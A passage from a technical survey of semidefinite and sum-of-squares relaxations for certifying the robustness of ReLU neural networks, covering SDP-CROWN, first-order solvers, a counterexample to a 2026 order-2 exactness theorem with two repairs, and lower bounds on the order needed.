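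Their program represents the slope of each ReLU at its input z by a variable u with u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0, so that u is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. For one hidden layer, the objective is quadratic. Every constraint involves only one input or one hidden unit, except the equations z = Wx + b, which connect all the inputs and hidden units and would remove the block structure.

Chen and colleagues therefore keep a single degree-one matrix for all the variables, add a small degree-two matrix for each input and each hidden unit, and impose the connecting equations only by requiring the average of −|z − Wx − b|² to be nonnegative. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) explains why this weak condition can suffice. The expression is never positive, so if the moments come from a probability distribution, its average can be nonnegative only if the expression is always zero. The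 condition can therefore lose tightness only for moments that do not come from any distribution.

For a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, this gives one matrix with 2,569 rows and 1,284 matrices with six rows each. The full degree-two matrix would have 3.3 million rows. The table compares the bounds for one label of such a network trained on MNIST. The lower bound is the steepest slope found at 50,000 random inputs.

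| Region | Lower bound | Degree-one | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ball of inputs | 9.69 | 17.85 (48 minutes) | 14.56 (3.4 hours) |
| Near one input | 8.20 | 16.07 (1.2 hours) | 12.70 (5.7 hours) |

The intermediate relaxation closes about two fifths of the gap to the lower bound and takes four to five times as long. On random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, it gave nearly the same bounds as degree one over the large region and strictly tighter bounds near a single input. A degree-three linear-programming method ran out of memory on the MNIST network.

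These computations take a long time, but the same set of Lipschitz constants can be used for every image. With perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, the constants certified 67.6% of the 10,000 MNIST test images, compared with about 65% for an earlier method. Adding hidden layers raises the degree of the objective, so the degree-one matrix no longer contains all the products in the objective and the method needs additional variables.

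In *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) stay at order 1 and add redundant constraints. Their networks use the sign function instead of ReLU, so every hidden unit outputs −1 or 1. They prove that for any such network with at least two hidden layers, there is an objective for which the plain order-1 bound is looser than a linear-programming bound. The order-2 bound is always at least as tight as the linear-programming bound but takes too much computation. The redundant constraints, which are products of constraints that already hold, as in the previous section, give the same guarantee at order 1.

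At order 1, their blocks are also smaller. Each multiplier is a number, so inputs that appear in the same constraint but are never multiplied together need no link. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 units, they replace the full matrix of 1,785 rows with 1,284 matrices of 502 rows each and get the same bound.

Yang and colleagues tested two networks of this size on 100 images each. On the first, with pixels free to change by one grey level out of 255, the linear program certified one image. Their relaxation certified 21, in 11 seconds on average, and an exact mixed-integer solver certified 50, in about four minutes. The exact solver usually certified more images when it had enough time. But for the largest ball-shaped input set on the same network, it certified only six images, in about nine minutes each, while the relaxation certified 13, in 34 seconds each.

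### Replacing the interior-point solver

Even at degree one, interior-point methods become too slow for large networks. First-order methods use less memory because they need only approximate multipliers and never store the matrix.

A certificate writes t minus the objective as vᵀSv plus terms that are nonnegative at every true solution. If the multipliers are poorly chosen, the smallest eigenvalue of S may be a negative number −μ. If activation bounds guarantee that |v|² is at most R at every true solution, then vᵀSv is at least −μR, so t + μR is still a valid upper bound on the objective. The solver can therefore improve the multipliers by gradient steps and stop at any time. It estimates the smallest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying S by a vector, which takes little more computation than multiplying by the network's weight matrices. These estimates approach the smallest eigenvalue from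 above, so a rigorous proof needs a separate check at the end.

Dathathri and colleagues introduced a first-order dual method of this kind in *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming* (2020). Chiu and Zhang (2023) instead used a low-rank factorisation, which Zhang and colleagues later applied to the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran the low-rank solver on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a ball of radius 1 around each image. The solver verified 53% of the images, and a PGD attack showed that no verifier could exceed 54%. The triangle relaxation, with the same activation bounds, verified 9%. So on this network the degree-one relaxation, strengthened by activation bounds, was nearly tight. Training had kept the network's Lipschitz constant small, so this result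 is compatible with the poor results on other networks with several layers.

The low-rank solver took about 18 minutes per image on this network, and its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of pre-activations. The solver was too slow for the other eight networks in the comparison, the smallest of which has 5,598 neurons.

### SDP-CROWN

Linear bound propagation works backwards from the output. At each layer, the bound has the form c·h plus a constant, where h contains the layer's outputs. The method replaces each output with a straight line in its pre-activation z, placed above the ReLU if the output's weight in c is positive and below it if the weight is negative. The final bound is linear in the inputs and easy to maximise. If the input set is a ball, ordinary methods choose lines that are valid on a box around the ball, which makes the constant too large. SDP-CROWN keeps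 the slopes of the lines and uses the degree-one relaxation to compute a smaller constant.

Suppose a layer's pre-activations lie in the ball of radius ρ around a point m. For any vector of slopes a and any λ > 0,

c·h ≤ a·z + ½λ(ρ² − |m|²) + |φ|²/(2λ),

where φᵢ is the largest of cᵢ − aᵢ + λmᵢ, aᵢ − λmᵢ and 0. Chiu and colleagues state the equivalent lower bound and obtain it by simplifying the dual of the semidefinite program until only λ remains. The method therefore adds one parameter per layer, where a full semidefinite relaxation has about n² for a layer of n units.

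There is also a direct proof, which again uses the negative part g = h − z. In the ball, ρ² − |m|² + 2m·z − |z|² is nonnegative, so we can add ½λ times this expression to c·h − a·z without making it smaller. Apart from the constant ½λ(ρ² − |m|²), each unit then contributes

(cᵢ − aᵢ + λmᵢ)hᵢ + (aᵢ − λmᵢ)gᵢ − ½λ(hᵢ² + gᵢ²).

At most one of hᵢ and gᵢ is nonzero. If s is the larger of the two, the term for unit i is at most φᵢs − ½λs², which never exceeds φᵢ²/(2λ). Summing over all units gives the bound.

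If the ball is centred at zero, the best λ is |φ|/ρ, and the constant becomes ρ|φ|. No smaller constant is valid for the same slopes, because c·h − a·z equals ρ|φ| at a point in the ball. That point has zᵢ = ρφᵢ/|φ| if cᵢ − aᵢ ≥ aᵢ, and zᵢ = −ρφᵢ/|φ| otherwise.

With the slopes used in ordinary propagation, the constant in its bound is ρ times the sum of the φᵢ, while the constant in SDP-CROWN's bound is ρ times the length of φ. SDP-CROWN therefore reduces the constant by at most a factor of √n. *SDP-CROWN* says "at least" in one passage, but the theorem gives an upper limit. For h₁ + h₂ on the unit disc, both slopes are ½, the constant falls from 1 to 0.71, and the final bound falls from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the true maximum.

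This exactness requires the pre-activations to fill a whole ball centred at zero. For the earlier six-unit network, the pre-activations lie on a two-dimensional slice of a ball of radius √3. SDP-CROWN's best bound there is 3/√2, the same as the plain degree-one bound, while the true maximum is 2. When the ball is not centred at zero, the method is also loose, as the plain relaxation is. For a single unit on [−2, 0], it gives ¼ instead of 0.

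In deeper networks, each layer needs its own ball. Its centre can be the pre-activations that the network computes for the original input, and its radius can be the input radius multiplied by the largest singular value of each weight matrix so far. The formula for the centre in *SDP-CROWN* leaves out the ReLUs between the matrices, so the resulting ball can miss the true values. Chiu and colleagues also describe versions that use an ellipsoid, or the intersection of an ellipsoid with a box, because a ball can fit poorly.

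They tested nine networks on 200 images each. The table shows the share of images verified for five of the networks. The Lipschitz column uses only the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The branching column gives the best result from three linear verifiers with branch and bound, which had a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Network | Neurons | Survived attack | SDP-CROWN | Lipschitz | Branching | α-CROWN |
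|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 29% | 41% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 7,934 | 52.5% | 43.5% (9 s) | 33% | 18% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 47.5% | 6% | 2.5% |

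On the fully connected network, SDP-CROWN verified far fewer images than the low-rank solver, which verified 53%, so it does not match the full degree-one relaxation there. On the other eight networks, it verified more images than any other method that finished.

All nine networks had been retrained to have a Lipschitz constant of about 1, which keeps the balls small in every layer. This training also helps the simple Lipschitz product, which SDP-CROWN beat by only 2.5 to 4 percentage points on MNIST but by 6 to 16.5 on CIFAR-10. On a normally trained network, the product of the singular values can be very large, and the balls may then be too big to help. Like the earlier comparison of linear verifiers, these experiments used only balls, so they provide little evidence about boxes.

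## What does the degree-two relaxation gain?

Order 2 gives the true maximum output of a single undecided ReLU on any interval, which order 1 does not. For pairs of units that share inputs, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita published an exactness theorem in July 2026. We found a two-unit counterexample to it, but the theorem becomes true if each undecided unit gets one extra variable. No such result can hold for all layers. On one network with five inputs and ten ReLUs, order 2 gives the same loose bound as order 1. (The proofs and small examples in this section are our own unless we name a source.)

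### One undecided unit

Let a unit have pre-activation z in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, output h and negative part g = h − z. The triangle's upper edge follows from the two product constraints derived earlier, h(u − h) ≥ 0 and g(|l| − g) ≥ 0. At degree one, a verifier has to add them. At order 2 they follow from the linear constraints, because a certificate may multiply a constraint by a square. For h(u − h), we use

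u·h(u − h) = h(u − h)² + h²(u − h).

The first term on the right is the constraint h ≥ 0 times a square. For the second, u − h equals (u − z) − g, so

h²(u − h) = h²(u − z) − h·(hg).

This is the constraint u − z ≥ 0 times a square, minus a multiple of the ReLU equation hg = 0. The same steps work for g(|l| − g), since |l| − g equals (z − l) − h:

|l|·g(|l| − g) = g(|l| − g)² + g²(z − l) − g·(hg).

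No term has degree above three, so the upper edge has an order-2 certificate. The other two edges, h ≥ 0 and g ≥ 0, are already constraints. By Farkas' lemma, any linear inequality that holds on a polygon is a nonnegative combination of the inequalities for its edges, plus a nonnegative constant. So every valid linear inequality in z and h has an order-2 certificate, and the relaxation is exact for every linear objective in these variables.

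On [−2.5, 0.5], order 2 gives the true maximum of 0.5, while the plain degree-one relaxation gives 0.5625. The proof also covers a unit with several inputs, because u − z and z − l are then sums of box constraints with nonnegative weights. If no two units in a layer share an input, we can add the units' certificates, so order 2 is exact for every weighted sum of the outputs, wherever the intervals are centred.

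The proof does not cover objectives in which an input appears separately from z.

### The matching theorem

Azuma and colleagues allow undecided units to share some inputs. They first replace every decided unit by its linear formula. Then they draw what they call the input-sharing graph, which has one vertex per undecided unit and an edge between two units if some input has a nonzero weight in both. Their theorem requires this graph to be a matching, so each undecided unit can share inputs with at most one other.

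Each joined pair must also meet two conditions:

- The two units' weights on the shared inputs are proportional. The shared inputs then affect both units only through a single weighted sum, t.
- For every possible value of t, each unit's private inputs (those it does not share) can make its pre-activation negative and can make it positive.

A pair that meets both is a "regular rank-one edge".

The theorem also restricts the objective. Decided units can add input-dependent terms to it, and for a joined pair these terms may depend only on t and on the two weighted sums of private inputs that enter the pre-activations. Azuma and colleagues leave this restriction out of their abstract. By the theorem, the order-2 relaxation is exact under all these conditions, even if each unjoined unit and each joined pair has its own moment matrix.

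Their worked example has four inputs between −1 and 1 and four hidden units:

h₁ = max(½x₁ + x₂, 0), h₂ = max(−½x₁ + x₃, 0), h₃ = max(x₄, 0), h₄ = max(x₂ + 2, 0).

The output is h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ + h₄. The fourth unit is always active, so we can replace it with x₂ + 2. The first two units share x₁, and the third shares nothing, so the graph is a matching. The shared input changes each of the first two pre-activations by at most ½, while the private inputs x₂ and x₃ can change them by 1 in either direction, so both pre-activations can take either sign for every x₁. The objective's only input term is x₂, and the theorem allows it because x₂ is the first unit's private input.

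The third unit contributes at most 0, at x₄ ≤ 0. The rest of the output never decreases as x₂ and x₃ grow, so both should be 1. It then equals

2 + 1 + (1 + ½x₁) + 2(1 − ½x₁) = 6 − ½x₁,

which is largest at x₁ = −1. The true maximum is 6.5.

Azuma and colleagues solved the order-2 program for the pair numerically and found a certificate for this value. The coefficients on the two sides of the certificate agree to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is strong numerical evidence but not an exact identity.

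The degree-one relaxation can be loose on a network that meets all the theorem's conditions, even with the box in quadratic form. Let **x**₁, **x**₂ and **x**₃ be unit vectors in a plane, at angles of 155, 8 and −6 degrees to **e**, and let **x**₄ = −**e**. The plain degree-one relaxation then allows an output of about 6.509, which is only a tiny amount above the true maximum.

### How the proof works

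Take a joined pair and rescale t so that it ranges over [−1, 1]. The pre-activations become

z₁ = p₁ + α₁t and z₂ = p₂ + α₂t,

where p₁ and p₂ come from the private inputs and the biases. Once t is fixed, the two units no longer affect each other.

The proof starts with one unit. At t = −1 and at t = 1, the convex hull of the unit's true pairs (z, h) is the usual triangle. For any t in between, every true pair is a weighted average of a point in the first triangle and a point in the second, with weights (1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2, because the limits of z change linearly with t and, by the second condition, the unit can be active or inactive at both ends. The convex hull of the unit's true points (t, z, h) is therefore the convex hull of the two triangles.

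The weights depend only on t, which both units share, so the averages for the two units combine into one average for the pair. A point (t, z₁, z₂, h₁, h₂) is therefore in the pair's convex hull whenever (t, z₁, h₁) and (t, z₂, h₂) are in the hulls of the two units, and no extra inequality involving both units is needed.

By Farkas' lemma, the pair's maximum minus its objective is then a nonnegative combination of inequalities that each involve t and only one unit. Azuma and colleagues use a one-unit theorem to give each inequality an order-2 certificate. They add these certificates to get one for the pair, then add the certificates for the pairs and the unjoined units to get one for the network.

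### The one-unit theorem that the proof imports

Azuma and colleagues use the one-unit theorem from the 2026 journal version of their earlier work. The theorem in the 2025 preprint, *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, is much narrower than the new proof requires.

| | 2025 preprint | Required in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the unit | One, with weight 1 | Two (t and p), with any weights |
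| Objective | The output h | Any linear function of t, z and h |
| Centre of the pre-activation interval | Not negative | Anywhere |
| Order | 1 | 2 |

Our certificate for one unit removes the conditions on the weights and the centre. It does not help with objectives in which t appears separately from z. The proof requires such objectives because the pair's inequalities generally contain t. No later version of the one-unit theorem can prove this step, because the required statement is false.

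To see this, keep only the first two units of the worked example and add up their outputs:

max(½x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(−½x₁ + x₃, 0).

This network meets every condition of the matching theorem. Since x₂ and x₃ are at most 1, the first output is at most 1 + ½x₁ and the second is at most 1 − ½x₁. The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network attains for every x₁ when x₂ = x₃ = 1.

Suppose some certificate proves that 2 − h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0. Consider the line of points where

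x₂ = x₃ = 1, h₁ = 1 + ½x₁, h₂ = 1 − ½x₁.

For x₁ between −1 and 1, these are true points of the network at which the output is 2, so every term of the certificate must be zero there. The constraints 1 − x₂, 1 − x₃, g₁ and g₂ are zero on this line, so their multipliers can take any nonnegative value. All the other inequality constraints are positive for −1 < x₁ < 1, so their multipliers must be zero on that segment. These multipliers and the term without a constraint are sums of squares, so each squared polynomial is also zero on the segment. A polynomial that is zero on a segment is zero on the whole line, and the first derivatives of its square are zero there too.

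At x₁ = −2, on the part of the line outside the box, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2. Differentiating both sides of the certificate with respect to h₁ at this point gives −1 on the left. On the right, the only possible contributions are the multiplier of g₁ and h₁ times the multiplier of the equation h₁g₁ = 0. The second is zero because h₁ = 0, so the multiplier of g₁ must equal −1. But that multiplier is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so no such certificate exists.

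The argument doesn't depend on the certificate's degree, so no order can prove the bound 2. Certificates of a fixed order also can't prove bounds arbitrarily close to 2. This network's true points include a solid region of each of its four linear pieces, which keeps the certificates' coefficients bounded. The polynomials that have a certificate of a given order therefore form a closed set, so if bounds arbitrarily close to 2 had certificates of that order, 2 would have one too. The relaxation is thus loose at every order. We have not computed the size of the gap at order 2. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of 2.5, and the plain degree-one relaxation can't prove a bound below 2.20.

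So the theorem is false as stated. The proof goes wrong only where it uses the one-unit result. Its description of the pair's convex hull is correct, and solving a small linear program based on that description gives the pair's exact maximum.

### Two repairs

The certificate fails because its multipliers must be nonnegative everywhere, including outside the box. A multiplier of 1 + x₁ for g₁ would work. It is nonnegative inside the box but negative at x₁ = −2, so it is not a sum of squares. If we add the product constraint (1 + x₁)g₁ ≥ 0, we get a certificate of degree one:

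1 + ½x₁ − h₁ = ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ − 2h₁)² + ½(1 − x₂²) + (1 + x₁)g₁ − 2h₁g₁.

The same identity, with −x₁ in place of x₁ and with x₃, h₂ and g₂ in place of x₂, h₁ and g₁, bounds the second unit. Adding the two bounds proves that the output is at most 2. The doubly nonnegative relaxation includes these products, so it is exact on this network. Order 2 with the constraints of Azuma and colleagues is not exact here, so a higher order does not always make product cuts redundant.

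The second repair works for every network that the theorem was meant to cover. Give each undecided unit a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive, and add the equations

a² = a, ag = 0, (1 − a)h = 0.

Let φ be any linear function of the inputs and h that is nonnegative at every true point of the unit. Since a² = a,

φ = a²φ + (1 − a)²φ.

When the unit is active, its true points form a polytope defined by the box constraints together with h ≥ 0 and g = 0. By Farkas' lemma, φ is a nonnegative combination of h and the box constraints, plus a multiple of g and a nonnegative constant. Multiplying by a² turns the inequalities into allowed terms and removes the g term, because ag = 0. The same argument with (1 − a)² covers the inactive case. All the terms have degree at most three, so φ has an order-2 certificate.

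This is the one-unit statement that the proof by Azuma and colleagues requires. The rest of their proof then holds, and order 2 is exact for matching networks that meet their conditions. This approach adds one variable per undecided unit.

### What matching excludes

On a fully connected layer, the theorem covers at most one undecided unit. If three units are undecided, each shares inputs with the other two, so the graph is not a matching. If only two are undecided, the graph is a matching, but neither unit has any private inputs. Each unit's pre-activation is then a single number once t is fixed, so it cannot be both negative and positive. The condition can therefore never hold in this case, although Azuma and colleagues write that it requires the shared part to cross zero.

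Convolutional layers rarely qualify either, because they usually apply several filters to the same patch of the image, and neighbouring patches often overlap.

Matching networks are also easy to verify without semidefinite programming. A joined pair has at most four combinations of active and inactive units, so four small linear programs give its exact maximum, and the number of programs grows linearly with the number of pairs. The theorem therefore matters mainly as a first step towards layers with more sharing. Azuma and colleagues list several cases as open: graphs without cycles in which a unit can have two or more neighbours, graphs with cycles, and pairs whose shared inputs affect them through more than one weighted sum.

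### Convergence as the order grows

If order 2 is loose, a verifier can go to order 3, 4 and so on. The bounds never get worse, because every certificate of one order is also a certificate of the next. They converge to the true maximum by a theorem Putinar proved in 1993, which Lasserre used to build his hierarchy of relaxations in 2001.

By Putinar's theorem, every polynomial that is strictly positive on the feasible set has a certificate of some finite degree, provided that the constraints also yield a certificate that the sum of the squared variables is bounded. ReLU networks on a box meet this condition because the box bounds the inputs, and certificates like those for a single unit then bound the hidden outputs layer by layer. If T is the true maximum, then for every ε > 0, T + ε minus the objective is strictly positive on the feasible set, so some order of the relaxation proves the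 bound T + ε.

The theorem does not establish which order is needed or guarantee that any order reaches T exactly. On the two-unit counterexample, the bounds converge to 2 but stay above it at every order.

With the extra variables a, the relaxation is guaranteed to be exact at order k + 1 for a network of any depth with k undecided units. The proof uses the 2ᵏ products that contain either a or 1 − a for each unit. These products add up to 1, and each equals its own square. Each product corresponds to one labelling of the units as active or inactive. The network is linear under that labelling, so Farkas' lemma provides the certificate as before. The terms have degree up to 2k + 1, so the certificate needs order k + 1. This guarantee has no practical use for large k, because the moment matrix then has more rows than there are labellings to check.

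No fixed order of the hierarchy can be exact for all networks unless P = NP. The semidefinite program at any fixed order has polynomial size, so the earlier argument from maximum cut applies.

### Lower bounds on the degree

Some lower bounds hold whether or not P = NP. In 2001, Grigoriev studied a version of the knapsack problem in which n numbers, each −1 or 1, must add up to 0. This is impossible when n is odd, but Grigoriev proved that every sum-of-squares proof of the impossibility has degree at least proportional to n.

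In 2003, Laurent proved a matching result for maximum cut. When n is odd, the largest cut in the complete graph on n vertices has (n² − 1)/4 edges, but every relaxation of order up to (n − 1)/2 gives an upper bound of n²/4.

Both results rest on a table of false moments, which gives a value for every product of up to n − 1 of the numbers as if they could all be ±1 and add up to 0. For n = 5, the value is −¼ for a product of two different numbers, 3/8 for a product of four, and 0 for a product of one or three. No actual set of ±1 numbers has these moments, but the order-2 moment matrix built from them is positive semidefinite, so the relaxation accepts them.

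We know of no published version of these results for ReLU networks, but a substitution is enough to transfer them. Take n inputs between −1 and 1, with n odd, and let m be their mean. Let the network compute

|x₁ − m| + |x₂ − m| + … + |xₙ − m|,

with a pair of ReLUs for each absolute value. This function is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the box. If j of the inputs are 1 and the rest are −1, the output is 4j(n − j)/n. For odd n, the largest such value is n − 1/n.

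Now let the inputs have the false moments. Their sum is 0 in the relaxation, so m is 0 and the pre-activations of each pair are xₖ and −xₖ. Let the pair's outputs be (1 + xₖ)/2 and (1 − xₖ)/2. Their product is (1 − xₖ²)/4, which is zero because xₖ² is 1, so the ReLU equations hold. Each output equals its own square, so the nonnegativity constraints hold. The box constraints then hold too, because 1 + xₖ and 1 − xₖ are twice the outputs. Each pair's outputs add up to 1, so the relaxation allows a total of n at every order up to (n − 1)/2.

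As in the six-unit example, degree one proves that a pair with pre-activations z and −z has a total output of at most (1 + z²)/2. Here z = xₖ − m for the k-th of n pairs. The squares of the xₖ − m add up to at most the sum of the xₖ², which is at most n, so the relaxation never allows a total output above n. If the box constraints are written in quadratic form at order 1, the bound is exactly n at every order from 1 to (n − 1)/2.

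| Inputs | ReLUs | True maximum | Bound | Orders that give this bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.667 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.8 | 5 | 1 and 2 |
| 7 | 14 | 6.857 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| 9 | 18 | 8.889 | 9 | 1 to 4 |

On the network with five inputs, degree two takes more computation than degree one and gives no tighter bound. The extra variables a do not help at these orders either, because setting a to (1 + xₖ)/2 for one unit of each pair and to (1 − xₖ)/2 for the other satisfies all their equations. The doubly nonnegative relaxation also gives n, because all its variables are positive multiples of 1 + xₖ or 1 − xₖ, and the false moments give every product of two of these a nonnegative value. On the network with three inputs and six ReLUs, the doubly nonnegative bound is 12.5% too high.

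On these networks, the gap shrinks from about 4% with five inputs to about 1% with nine. The lower bound therefore shows that the relaxation can need a high order to be exact, but not that low orders give poor bounds.
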